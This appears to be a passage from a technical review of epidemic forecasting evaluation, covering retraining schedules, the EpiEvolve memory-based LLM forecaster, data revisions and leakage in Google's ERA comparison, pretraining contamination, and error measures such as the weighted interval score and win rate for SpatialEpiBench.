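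The table below shows the WIS of each trained median ensemble divided by that of the equal-weight median, so numbers below 1 mean that training helped. Frutos and colleagues label two national scores for 2023–24, 0.99 and 1.02, as the two-week median. The table uses 1.02 because they attribute 0.99 to the two-week mean in their text.

| Season | US total: 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | States: 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
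|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2023–24 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 2024–25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

For national admissions, a six-week window was the best or tied for best in the first two seasons and the worst in the third. Frutos and colleagues suggest that recent performance was a better guide in 2024–25 because that season had several peaks and rapid changes. Weighted means performed even less predictably. The two-week mean had the best national score of any ensemble in 2024–25, at 0.80, but scored 2.32 in 2022–23.

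In each season at least one trained ensemble beat the untrained one, but there were six trained versions, and the best of six will often look good by luck. An agency also has to choose a training window in October, before it knows whether the season will be smooth. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the equal-weight median may still be the better choice for now.

The study shows that the best amount of history changes from one flu season to the next, so a benchmark that tests one length over a few seasons could easily pick a value that fails in the next one. However, the study does not test retraining of the forecasting models themselves, and its ensembles learn only a single θ for each week.

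The other study, *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), examines how a model performs when its weights stay fixed. Each week, models forecast the trend in COVID-19 hospitalisations for the 50 US states by choosing one of five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. The main model was Qwen3-14B, a large language model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further from its existing weights) on data up to the end of May 2021. They then tested it for 81 weeks, to December 2022, while one variant of the virus replaced another.

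EpiEvolve never changes the model's weights after May 2021. It stores each forecast with its outcome and a one-sentence note on what went wrong or right. Before a new forecast, it retrieves eight similar past cases and adds them to the model's input. Cases from earlier variant periods count for less. Every four weeks it also turns recurring errors into short rules, such as predicting a rise when a new variant is emerging and admissions have been flat. A separate detector starts a new period when the dominant variant changes or errors are unusually large.

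These are the shares of correct forecasts in each variant period:

| Method | Delta and before | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.587 | 0.713 | 0.642 | 0.431 | 0.456 |
| Periodic fine-tuning | 0.587 | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.460 | 0.490 |
| Claude, given examples but not fine-tuned | 0.563 | 0.624 | 0.561 | 0.479 | 0.447 |
| EpiEvolve | 0.624 | 0.751 | 0.687 | 0.563 | 0.582 |

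The fixed model worked well for about a year, then lost much of its accuracy when BA.5 arrived. In the retail data, a year without retraining reduced accuracy by only a few per cent. Periodic fine-tuning recovered only a little of the loss after BA.5. Over the whole period it was barely better than fixed weights, averaging 0.566 against 0.561, while EpiEvolve averaged 0.629.

The comparison lacks a persistence rule that repeats last week's category and a model refitted from scratch on recent data. Without them, we can't conclude that a memory of past errors matters more than new weights, or tell how much of the drop under BA.5 came from outdated weights and how much from trends that were harder to predict. The CDC hub's ensemble also did badly, scoring 0.139 under BA.5. That is worse than guessing at random among five categories, probably because of how Lu and colleagues converted its numerical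 forecasts into categories.

The size of EpiEvolve's advantage is also somewhat uncertain. Its default settings performed best in a sensitivity test on the same 81 weeks used for the main result. Retrieving four cases instead of eight reduced the average to 0.612, still well above the fixed model. Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its pretraining text may include accounts of the waves it was forecasting.

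The reported recovery lag after a new variant was 5 weeks with fixed weights and 2 with EpiEvolve. This lag is the number of weeks until a method reaches its own later average in the new period, so a method that settles at poor performance has an easier target. Benchmarks that compare recovery should measure every method against the same reference, such as the error of a persistence forecast in the same weeks.

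### Refitting, fine-tuning and pretrained models

SpatialEpiBench's schedule is designed for models trained from scratch. Its main advantage is that the information behind each forecast is easy to state, since it consists of 100 observations and the map of borders. But the schedule discards the data from every earlier wave, and because training starts from random weights, two refits on nearly the same data can give somewhat different forecasts.

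Fine-tuning starts from the previous weights and trains briefly on new data. It takes less compute than refitting from scratch, and the weights may retain something from earlier waves. However, it makes the amount of training history harder to define. If a model begins with 100 observations and updates every 8 steps, by its fifth fit it has been trained on 132, even if each update uses only the latest 100. A fine-tuned model can therefore beat one refitted from scratch because it has been trained on more of the epidemic. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the extra data, a benchmark could include a version refitted from scratch on all past data.

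Pretrained time-series models are trained on large collections of other series and can forecast a new one without any fitting. Researchers have tried them on influenza, RSV, chickenpox and dengue, with good short-term results where records were short or irregular. The 12-observation lookback would severely restrict these models, because the input is their only information about the epidemic. A fairer rule would give them the whole history that the other models train on. Their pretraining data may also overlap with the test period, which can make them look better than they would be in a new epidemic.

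A benchmark could deal with these differences by giving every method the same data at each origin and reporting two sets of results. In one, all methods follow the same schedule, which helps researchers compare model designs. In the other, each method uses the retraining interval, history and lookback that suit it, which is closer to what an agency would do. Developers would have to choose these settings on an early part of the series and keep them fixed for the scored part. Otherwise they could try ten schedules and report the one that happened to score best.

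Some methods would not retrain at a fixed interval. Zanotti proposes retraining only when recent errors exceed a threshold, and EpiEvolve's detector works on a similar principle. A benchmark can include these methods as long as the trigger uses only errors from forecasts whose outcomes had been reported when the agency decided whether to retrain.

Alongside accuracy, a benchmark should report the time for one refit, the time for one round of forecasts, the total time for the replay, and the hardware. It should list tuning separately, because a method that runs quickly can take very long to set up. An agency doesn't have to do the original training of a pretrained model, but someone has to pay the fees or buy the hardware to run it. An agency with 50 regions probably has enough computing power to refit a small network every week, so Zanotti's savings matter much less to it than to Walmart.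 They matter more to the benchmark's designers, who have to repeat every refit for years of data and for every model they add.

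## What could the forecaster have known on the day?

The rolling evaluations described so far start from a finished dataset and hide every value dated after the forecast origin. An agency working on that date would have had different numbers, because hospitals and laboratories report late and agencies keep correcting their figures for weeks. A model given the corrected figures can look much better in a test than it would have been in use.

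### One week's count in four vintages

*Back2Future* (Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash, 2021) gives an example of how a published figure changes. An agency first reports 223 for a week. A week later it raises the figure to 236, leaves it there for another week, and then raises it to 404, where it stays. The first figure was 45% below the final one. The table below uses this sequence as the row for week 10 and adds invented figures for the weeks around it. Each column is a data vintage, meaning the dataset as it stood at the end of a given week.

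| Week of admission | After week 10 | After week 11 | After week 12 | After week 13 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 9 | 370 | 370 | 370 | 370 |
| Week 10 | 223 | 236 | 236 | 404 |
| Week 11 | | 410 | 418 | 420 |
| Week 12 | | | 431 | 435 |

At the end of week 10, a forecaster had only the first column, in which admissions fell from 370 to 223. Persistence would have forecast 223 for week 11 and missed the final value of 420 by 197. The rule that repeats the latest change would have forecast 76 and missed by 344. If a benchmark instead uses the final column, cut off after week 10, the same two rules forecast 404 and 438 and miss by only 16 and 18.

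One week later, late reports cause the opposite error. Week 10 is now at 236 and week 11 at 410, so the change rule forecasts 584 for week 12, but the final value was 435. The agency would have seen a collapse followed by a surge, although admissions were rising slowly throughout.

Pseudo-real-time evaluation cuts off the finalised data at each forecast origin. True vintage evaluation gives the model the dataset as it stood at each origin, including the incomplete data for the most recent weeks. Both normally score the forecasts against finalised data, because the agency wants to know how many people actually needed a bed.

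Revisions in real data can be large. Kamarthi and colleagues saved weekly copies of COVID-19 deaths and 20 other signals, such as test results and mobility data, for the 50 US states, and tracked revisions to more than 30,000 values from the second half of 2020. For the median signal, the first published value was on average 32% away from the final one. Signals took about four weeks on average to settle within 5% of their final value, and deaths took about three. Values from Georgia settled in 1.6 weeks and values from Texas in 3.8, so the same forecasting model would have had much better inputs in Georgia than in Texas.

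Those data come from the first year of the pandemic, but late reporting has continued. In one edition of its *RSV Ensemble Forecasts*, CDC listed 30 states, Washington D.C. and Puerto Rico where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week, and warned that this could affect the forecasts.

Scoring too early can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. When Kamarthi and colleagues scored death forecasts against the first published counts, the mean absolute error was 9.6 lower on average than against the final counts, and 22.6 lower in Texas. This is probably because models trained on incomplete counts learn to predict incomplete counts. Benchmark designers should therefore wait several weeks after the last target date before scoring, and state which vintage they used as the truth.

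Some forecasters can partly correct for revisions. Back2Future, a method from Kamarthi and colleagues, learns how each signal usually changes after publication and uses this to adjust another model's forecasts. It improved the forecasts of leading COVID-19 hub models by 6.7% to 11.2%. Pseudo-real-time evaluation cannot measure this ability because it uses finalised data, which need no correction.

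### Google's 11% improvement

A well-known forecasting result from Google shows how much revisions can matter. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) presents Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in which a large language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score on a task, and a search procedure picks which versions to develop further. One task was to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season, for the current week and the next three.

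In a rolling evaluation, ERA developed and selected a model for each forecasting period using the preceding six weeks, and that model then forecast the period. The mean WIS was 25.9 for Google's model and 29.1 for CDC's hub ensemble, an improvement of 11%. In further experiments, ERA wrote new versions of hub teams' methods and combined them, and 14 of its models beat the ensemble. *Nature* published the work in May 2026.

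All the data came from a single snapshot taken on 1 May 2025, so Google's models worked from figures that hospitals had corrected throughout the season. The ensemble combined forecasts that teams had submitted live, using the data that had arrived by each deadline. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged that they ignored "potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". A forecaster at the University of Virginia had raised this problem days after the preprint appeared. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025) warned that models with strong historical results had failed in real time because of late and corrected reports.

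In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) measured the effect using replication files that Google's researchers shared. For each state and week, they calculated how much the last value available to live forecasters later changed. They then compared Google's forecasts with the ensemble's within groups. Relative WIS here is Google's mean WIS divided by the ensemble's.

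| Later change in the last value | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the last value barely changed, the two were equally good. Where it changed by more than 25%, Google's WIS was 31% lower. Grouping by the change in admissions gives a similar result, with a relative WIS of 1.01 where the value changed by at most one admission and 0.81 where it changed by more than 25 admissions.

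The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, account for 20% of the difference, with a mean WIS of 88 for Google and 189 for the ensemble. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024 account for 28% of the difference, and holiday weeks are especially prone to revision.

Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain. Their figures show that leakage explains much of the gain, but "virtually the whole" is harder to establish. Without the state-weeks in the bottom row of the table, Google's model still beats the ensemble by 7%. Its 8% gain where the last value changed by only 1–5% seems large for such a small correction, though some of that gain may come from corrections to earlier weeks, which the grouping leaves out. Grouping by the change in the number of admissions supports their conclusion better. The rounded ratios imply that about three quarters of the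 gain comes from the 19% of state-weeks whose last value changed by more than 25 admissions.

The corrected data probably also affected which programs ERA chose. A search on finalised figures favours programs that rely heavily on the latest value, while a search on vintages would favour programs that rely on it less. Rerunning ERA on the vintages, with everything else unchanged, would measure both effects. Bracher and Funk analysed the existing forecasts instead, so it is unclear how much of the 11% would remain.

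### The live test in 2025–26

Google Research (2026) reports that Google began submitting weekly forecasts to the flu hub in November 2025 and joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs late that year. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of machine-written models consistently matched or beat CDC's hub ensembles over the season. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reports that Google's forecasts had the best season-average WIS for all three diseases. The team submitted every forecast before the outcome was known, so later corrections to the data could not have helped.

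The evaluation was not fully independent of Google. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, consulted on the project and co-wrote the paper by Martinson and colleagues. RSV had no public leaderboard in April, so Google relied on its own analysis. But anyone can rescore the hub submissions. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, also tracks Google's flu entries.

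The live result is compatible with Bracher and Funk's analysis. They showed that the 2024–25 comparison favoured Google, but found that its model matched the ensemble where the data barely changed, which they called impressive. The live system also combined many models, whereas the earlier one selected a single model for each period. Relative performance can change considerably between seasons too.

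The two sets of scores also measure different things. The 11% gain was in WIS on raw admission counts, so states with many admissions dominate the score. Google's April rankings used WIS on log-transformed counts, where a 10% miss counts about the same in Wyoming as in Texas. The live season is good evidence that the newer system works, but it doesn't show that the older one would have beaten the ensemble by 11%.

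### Training targets from after the origin

Future data can leak into training even when published values are never revised. In a rolling evaluation, the last training input has to end one full horizon before the forecast origin, because later inputs have targets that extend past the origin. Reporting delays move this limit earlier. For 28-day forecasts from day 200, the last usable input would normally end on day 172. If reports take three days to arrive, the newest published value is for day 197, and the last usable input ends on day 169.

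Models that update after every new observation are especially prone to this mistake. *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2027) applies the same rule to models that forecast a block of steps at once, where a target is complete only when the last step of its block has arrived. Some methods also learn from the part of an unfinished block that has already arrived, which is legitimate as long as they use nothing later.

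A benchmark can prevent training on data published after the forecast origin by storing a publication date with every training target and stopping the program if any date is later than the origin. If each horizon has a separate model, the short-horizon models can train on more recent examples. For instance, a one-day model can train on an input that ended yesterday, because its target is today's value.

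### Scaling, filling gaps and smoothing

Scaling a series by its all-time maximum reveals the height of future waves, and filling gaps can reveal the future more directly. In the first table of invented admissions, North had 34 in week 4, 52 in week 5 and 63 in week 6. Suppose the week 5 report never arrived and the benchmark's designer filled the gap with the midpoint of its neighbours, 48.5. A forecaster at the end of week 5 who repeats the latest change gets 48.5 + 14.5 = 63, which is exactly right because the 48.5 was calculated using the week 6 value. Carrying the last known value forward would fill week 5 with 34 and give a forecast of 34 for week 6. To avoid the leak, the program should fill gaps separately at each origin, using only values reported by then.

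Smoothing can leak future data in the same way. A centred 7-day average for Monday includes Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. If daily cases are 100 up to Monday and 170 from Tuesday, the centred average for Monday is already 130. A trailing average, which uses only Monday and the six days before it, is still 100.

Two of the SpatialEpiBench datasets, which cover hospital stays and doctor visits from insurance claims, use trailing averages. Lyu and colleagues do not say whether the averages in CPRadmissions or the Gaussian smoothing in DVcli use later days. Even a trailing average makes short-horizon forecasts easier, because consecutive values share six of their seven days and tomorrow's value is largely fixed already. An agency has the same advantage in practice, so this is not a leak, but a low one-day error on such data is weak evidence of a model's skill.

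Any other quantity calculated once from the whole series, such as a matrix of how similar regions are, can cause the same problem. To catch most of these errors, a researcher can replace every value after a chosen origin with random numbers, rerun the entire pipeline with the same random seed, and compare the new forecasts from that origin with the original ones. If they differ, the pipeline is using information from the future. This check will not catch data revisions, because the corrected values lie before the origin and are not replaced.

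### Models that have already trained on the test data

A pretrained model may have learned from the test series before the benchmark began, and no rolling procedure can undo that. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 published pretrained forecasting models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of these models.

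They also report an experiment by Aksu and colleagues on Moirai, one of these models. The experiment compared a version trained on data with no overlap with the test set to an earlier published version whose training collection included 0.1% of the test data. The exposed version's mean absolute percentage error was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long. The advantage was 4 points for the small model and 34 for the large one, which suggests that larger models retain more of what they trained on.

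The true effect may be smaller. In Meyer and colleagues' detailed results, six pairs of errors for one hourly dataset reappear under another dataset at the next shorter horizon, which looks like a copying mistake. Without those two datasets, the large model's advantage is about 18 points and the small model's is between 6 and 7. The two versions were also trained on different collections, so leakage may not explain the whole difference, but even a few points can change the order of a leaderboard.

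A model can also learn about the test period from related series. Meyer and colleagues describe a test in which a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid without training on it. Its error was 43% lower when the training data for buses, trains and roads ran through the test period than when they stopped before it. In their own test, the researchers trained a small model on 484 series, which excluded the S&P 500 but included seven other stock indices, among them the Dow Jones and Germany's DAX. When the data for those seven indices extended through the 2020 crash, the model's average error on the S&P 500 up to 1 May 2020 was 190, compared with 217 when they stopped in December 2019. The error was lower in eight of ten runs.

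Epidemic data are probably just as vulnerable, because a COVID-19 wave shows up in many countries and many kinds of data at about the same time. A model pretrained on European hospital admissions or mobility data up to spring 2022 has been trained on the timing of the Omicron wave, even if its training data exclude US admissions.

Meyer and colleagues propose that a clean test use new data and that every test date fall after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. Nine of the 11 main SpatialEpiBench datasets end by 2024. For a model with training data up to the start of 2025, only the last part of the other two datasets (weekly deaths and doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms) could meet the date requirement. The same concern applies to *EpiCastBench* (2026), which compares 15 models on 40 public epidemic datasets, because some of the models are pretrained and pretraining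 collections draw heavily on public data.

### What SpatialEpiBench's snapshots can show

SpatialEpiBench is a pseudo-real-time evaluation. Its models receive only observations dated up to the forecast origin, but with finalised values. Lyu and colleagues list this as a limitation because finalised snapshots do not show how uncertain the data were at the time.

All 14 methods in the benchmark work from the same corrected figures, so it avoids the flaw in Google's comparison and can show which methods forecast better from complete data. Its absolute errors are probably lower than an agency would have had at the time, so comparing them with the scores of live hub forecasts would repeat Google's mistake.

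Persistence might lose some of its lead in live use because it depends entirely on the latest value, which is often the least complete. The weekly death series, for instance, counts deaths by the week they occurred, and death certificates arrive late. A live persistence forecast would often repeat a partial count, while a model that uses 12 weeks of data could rely less on the newest count. But the networks also rely on recent values, and might do even worse if their training data were full of false declines. Settling this would require a vintage evaluation.

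Testing on finalised data, which have few reporting gaps, may also miss a benefit of spatial information. If half of one state's hospitals miss a reporting deadline, complete reports from neighbouring states could help a model estimate the missing admissions. Adjacency-informed models did poorly in SpatialEpiBench on complete records, but data from neighbouring states could still help when the latest reports are missing.

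### Storing and rebuilding vintages

A dataset with vintages needs one extra column for the date the agency published each value, alongside the region, the date the value describes, and the value. To rebuild the dataset as of 15 January, a program takes the newest record published by that day for each region and date described.

Delphi, a group at Carnegie Mellon, runs the Epidata repository of disease data. According to the university, Epidata preserves each version, or vintage, of the data, not only the finalised numbers. Seven of the 11 main SpatialEpiBench datasets come from Epidata, so the benchmark's designers could probably repeat at least part of the comparison on vintages. Bracher and Funk also point to EpiBenchmark, from the Atlantic Coast Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics and Analytics (ACCIDDA), which downloads vintages and freezes them so that others can reproduce the scores.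 It is at an early stage (version 0.0.1).

Many older datasets have no stored vintages. One workaround is to discard the newest weeks and forecast only from figures that are unlikely to be revised much further. If revisions take four weeks, a one-week-ahead forecast must predict five weeks past the last usable value, which is much harder than the agency's task. Another workaround is to add artificial reporting delays based on a later period for which vintages exist. That works only if reporting habits stayed similar, which is doubtful for 2020. For current data, a benchmark's designers can save a copy every week.

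### Replaying the past or forecasting live

A prospective test, such as a season in a forecast hub, rules out all the leaks described above, but it is slow.

| | Pseudo-real-time | Vintage replay | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the model receives | Finalised, cut at the origin | As published at the origin | Live |
| Time to a result | Hours or days | Hours or days, if vintages exist | A season, plus time for corrections |
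| Seasons available | All on record | Those with stored vintages | One more each year |
| Risk from data revisions | Yes | No | No |
| Risk from pretraining on the test period | Yes | Yes | No |

A live season of the flu hub, with 53 locations and roughly 30 weekly rounds, gives about 1,600 location-weeks, slightly more than the 1,430 in Google's retrospective study. But they all come from one winter, and flu tends to rise in many states at the same time. A replay can cover several winters, including unusual ones.

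Someone also has to run the model, check its output and submit it on time every week. If they find a bug in January, they cannot redo November's forecasts. Even a small design question, such as which of four retraining intervals works best, would take four separate entries for a whole season, while a replay could test all four on the same past data in a few days.

A team that submits forecasts live can still enter several models and publicise the best one afterwards. Delphi's flu page lists two entries from Google, and some groups have more. Teams can avoid this by naming their main entry before the season starts.

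Bracher and Funk recommend testing models prospectively in the hubs, and carefully reconstructing the original data for retrospective work. A sensible compromise is to develop models on data vintages, freeze the chosen one, and enter it in a hub for a season. The live season also tests whether the replay was sound. If the frozen model did far better against the hub ensemble in the replay than it does live, the season may have been unusual, but the developers should also check whether later data leaked into the replay.

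## Which error measures and simple forecasts should models be judged by?

When a replay finishes, the benchmark has thousands of stored forecasts and the values that were later observed. The method used to turn these into a score for each model can affect how the models rank.

### Large and small regions

Suppose two models forecast next week's hospital admissions in two regions, Large and Small. Large has 20 million people and had 2,000 admissions last week, while Small has 500,000 people and had 20. Model A forecasts 2,150 admissions in Large and 20 in Small, and model B forecasts 2,100 and 38. Actual admissions are 2,200 in Large and 40 in Small. The table gives each model's error in each region on four scales.

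| Scale | A: Large | A: Small | A: both | B: Large | B: Small | B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions (RMSE) | 50 | 20 | 38.1 | 100 | 2 | 70.7 |
| Relative to persistence's miss (mean) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Admissions per 100,000 people (RMSE) | 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Logarithm of admissions plus one (mean) | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

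Model A has the lower RMSE even though it completely missed a doubling in Small. Even if it had forecast zero admissions there, its RMSE would be 45.3, still lower than model B's. Model B is clearly better on the other three scales.

The relative errors in the second row are each model's error divided by that of persistence, which missed by 200 in Large and 20 in Small. The division has to be done within each region, because Large would still determine the result if we divided overall RMSEs. Persistence's overall RMSE is 142, which gives a ratio of 0.27 for model A and 0.50 for model B.

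Rates per head remove the effect of population but give small regions too much influence. If admissions vary by chance like independent events (a Poisson distribution), even a perfect model's forecast for Small, where 40 admissions are expected, will typically be off by about 6, or 1.3 per 100,000 people. Its forecast for Large will typically be off by about 47, which is only 0.2 per 100,000. Its errors per head will therefore be about five times as large in Small as in Large.

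Five of the 11 main SpatialEpiBench datasets are shares or rates, and the other six are counts. Lyu and colleagues report a persistence RMSE of 0.79 for US state cases seven days ahead. That can't be a number of cases, so they must have computed the errors on rescaled data. Wyoming affects the RMSE about as much as California does if they rescaled each state separately, but the largest states dominate it if they used one factor for all states.

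### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend scoring the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes as well as their ordinary values. The difference between two logarithms depends on the ratio of the numbers, so large and small regions count about equally on the log scale.

A logarithmic score also measures how well a model forecast the growth rate. Suppose a region has 100 cases and they grow at a rate of 0.3 a week for two weeks, reaching 182. A model that assumes a rate of 0.2 forecasts 149 and misses by 33, while one that assumes 0.4 forecasts 223 and misses by 40. Both rates are off by 0.1, but on the ordinary scale the model that forecast too little growth has the smaller error. On the logarithmic scale, both miss by 0.2.

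Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add a constant to every value before taking logs. With a constant of 1, forecasting one case when there were none gives an error of 0.69, the same as forecasting about half the true number in a large state. With a constant of 0.001, the error is 6.9, and regions with few cases dominate the average. When Bosse and colleagues tried 0.001 on European data, the countries with the fewest cases had the most weight.

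Their rule of thumb is that the constant hardly matters for values more than five times its size. A constant of 1 is therefore a poor choice for data such as test positivity. If the share of positive tests doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the logarithm of the share plus one rises by only 0.05, so the transformation has almost no effect. A benchmark with mixed data needs a suitable constant for each dataset.

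Bosse and colleagues compared scores on the ordinary and logarithmic scales for seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022. The two scales usually ranked the models similarly for a single forecast, but the rankings differed noticeably for averages over many countries and dates. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales. The ordinary scale heavily penalised models that kept forecasting growth after a peak, while the logarithmic scale gave more weight to missing the start of a rise from low numbers.

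The better scale depends on what the forecasts are for. Bracher, Ray and colleagues argue in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021) that places with many cases should count more because they matter more for public health. A national agency with a fixed stock of ventilators would probably agree, since a miss of 200 beds matters more than a miss of 20. But a health officer in Small needs to know whether the model works there, which an average dominated by Large doesn't show.

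A forecasting method's ranking can depend heavily on the level of detail at which it is judged. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested methods on 67 months of data from 1,887 customers of an online marketplace. A company's existing method ranked second of 19 for the market total but 23rd of 25 for individual customers. An epidemic model could likewise forecast national totals well and individual states badly.

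### The weighted interval score

So far each forecast has been a single number. Forecast hubs ask for a median and a set of prediction intervals, and most now score them with the WIS, which Bracher and colleagues explain in detail. A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. If an interval runs from l to u and α is the chance that the outcome falls outside it (0.1 for a 90% interval), its score for an outcome y is

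IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(0, l − y) + (2/α) × max(0, y − u)

The first term is the width of the interval, which penalizes vague forecasts. The other two terms penalize outcomes below or above the interval. These penalties are steeper for intervals with higher stated coverage. Each admission by which the outcome misses the interval adds 4 points for a 50% interval and 20 points for a 90% interval.

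The WIS combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × IS(αₖ)] / (K + ½)

Suppose a model forecasts a median of 30 admissions for Small, with a 50% interval from 24 to 36 and a 90% interval from 15 to 50. The outcome is 40.

| Part of the forecast | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.00 |
| 50% interval, 24 to 36 | 12 + 4 × 4 = 28 | 0.25 | 7.00 |
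| 90% interval, 15 to 50 | 35 | 0.05 | 1.75 |

The contributions add up to 13.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 5.5. Of this, 1.9 comes from the width of the intervals and 3.6 from forecasting too low.

An overconfident model with the same median might give a 50% interval from 29 to 31 and a 90% interval from 28 to 32, and its WIS would be 9.1. If the outcome had been exactly 30, it would have scored 0.3 and the more cautious model 1.9. The WIS is a proper scoring rule because forecasters get the best average score over many forecasts by stating the uncertainty they really have.

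Until the 2018–19 season, CDC's FluSight competition used a score that gave credit for probability assigned to values close to the outcome as well as to the outcome itself. Users found this score easier to interpret, but Bracher and colleagues note that it was improper, so a team could expect a better score by reporting a forecast that differed from its true belief.

Two scores can also rank the same pair of bad forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare forecast F, with a mean of 60, and forecast G, with a mean of 80 and less spread, when the outcome is 190. F does slightly better on the logarithmic score, which is based on the probability given to the exact outcome, because its wider spread gives 190 a higher probability. G does better on the WIS because its values are closer to 190. *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives WIS values of 105.3 for F and 88.9 for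 G, slightly higher than in the original paper. A hospital preparing for the worst 5% of cases would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F, so G would have been more useful.

The WIS also works on the logarithmic scale, provided the forecasts and outcomes are log-transformed before the score is computed. Bosse and colleagues showed in a simulation that taking the logarithm of the finished scores instead rewards forecasts that are about 10% too narrow.

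### Why SpatialEpiBench scores only point forecasts

Lyu and colleagues leave out the WIS because most of the methods they test produce only one number per forecast. They say others can add probabilistic scores as more spatial models start to produce probabilistic forecasts.

A point forecast doesn't show how confident the model is, so the benchmark can't test whether a model gave a useful range before a surge. The result also depends on which single number the model was trained to give. Suppose a region has an 80% chance of 100 admissions next week and a 20% chance of 600. Forecasting the mean, 200, gives the lowest RMSE in the long run, even though 200 admissions can't happen, while forecasting the median, 100, gives the lowest mean absolute error. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that comparisons are unfair when the error measure matches the training objective of only one of the models.

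Point forecasts can be scored with WIS, because the WIS of a single number is its absolute error. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* scored models this way when they gave only point forecasts. Such models are at a disadvantage, though. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, a forecaster with a perfect median and perfect intervals has an expected score about 29% lower (better) than one who gives only the perfect median.

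SpatialEpiBench could instead build intervals for all its methods from their past errors, as CDC's own baseline does. According to the software documentation for *cdc baseline forecaster*, that baseline repeats the last value and derives its intervals from the past errors of this rule. The same step could be added to every network in the benchmark without changing how it is trained, provided that the intervals at each forecast origin use only errors already known by then.

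### Nine metrics

SpatialEpiBench reports nine metrics:

- mean squared error, root mean squared error and mean absolute error
- median squared error and median absolute error
- the three mean-based errors again, leaving out zeros and outliers
- the win rate, which is the share of forecasts closer to the outcome than persistence

Three of the nine measures are essentially the squares of others, so on any one set of forecasts each ranks the models in the same order as the measure it squares. That leaves six different measures. The main results use RMSE, filtered RMSE and the win rate.

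Median errors need care in a benchmark that is partly about outbreaks, because they depend only on the middle of the errors and can be low even for a model that misses every surge badly. In the Australian case data, 52% of the values are zero, so persistence may have a median error at or near zero, which would make comparing other models' median errors with it almost meaningless.

### Ties in the win rate

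Lyu and colleagues count a forecast as a win only if it is more accurate than persistence. When a region had no cases at the forecast origin and still has none on the target date, persistence is exactly right, so no model can win. A model that also forecasts zero ties, and a network that outputs 0.02 loses.

In the Australian data, 52% of values are zero, so the share of forecasts with a zero at both ends could be anywhere from about 4% to 52%. It is probably towards the upper end at short horizons, since some states went for long periods without cases. If the share is 45%, no model can have a win rate above 55%. A model that beat persistence in 80% of the remaining forecasts would have a win rate of 44%, and would appear to lose more often than it won.

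Counting a tie as half a win would help a model that forecasts exactly zero, but not the network that outputs 0.02. For case counts, the benchmark could round forecasts to whole numbers first. With both changes, the model in this example would reach 67% if its forecasts rounded to zero in all the quiet cases. The benchmark could also report the win rate only for cases where persistence made an error, and state the share of cases left out.

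The win rate also favours forecasts that stay close to the current value. Suppose a region had 34 admissions this week, and next week's number is equally likely to be 30, 37, 46 or 60. A forecast of 42 is near the middle of the possible outcomes but beats persistence only if the number is 46 or 60, so it wins half the time. A forecast of 35 wins for all three increases, or 75% of the time, but it has a higher RMSE (13.9 against 11.3) and would give a hospital almost no warning of an increase.

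This happens because the win rate ignores the size of the improvement. A model can get a high win rate by predicting a small change from the last value in the likely direction. The win rate is useful for checking whether a few large errors explain a poor RMSE, but it should not be the basis for choosing a model.

### Does the outlier filter remove the peaks?

Lyu and colleagues calculate filtered errors that leave out targets that are zero or flagged by an outlier rule. They sensibly argue that zeros and extreme values can come from late or batched reports, holidays, corrections or the suppression of small counts, and that a model shouldn't necessarily be penalised for failing to predict them.

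The rule uses the interquartile range, which is the distance between the value that a quarter of the data lie below (Q1) and the value that a quarter lie above (Q3). It flags anything more than 1.5 times this range below Q1 or above Q3. That is about 0.7% of values in normally distributed data, but in the dataset summary, outliers make up between 3.1% (US test positivity) and 18.7% (Australian cases). These shares may not match the metric exactly, because the metric applies the rule only to nonzero targets.

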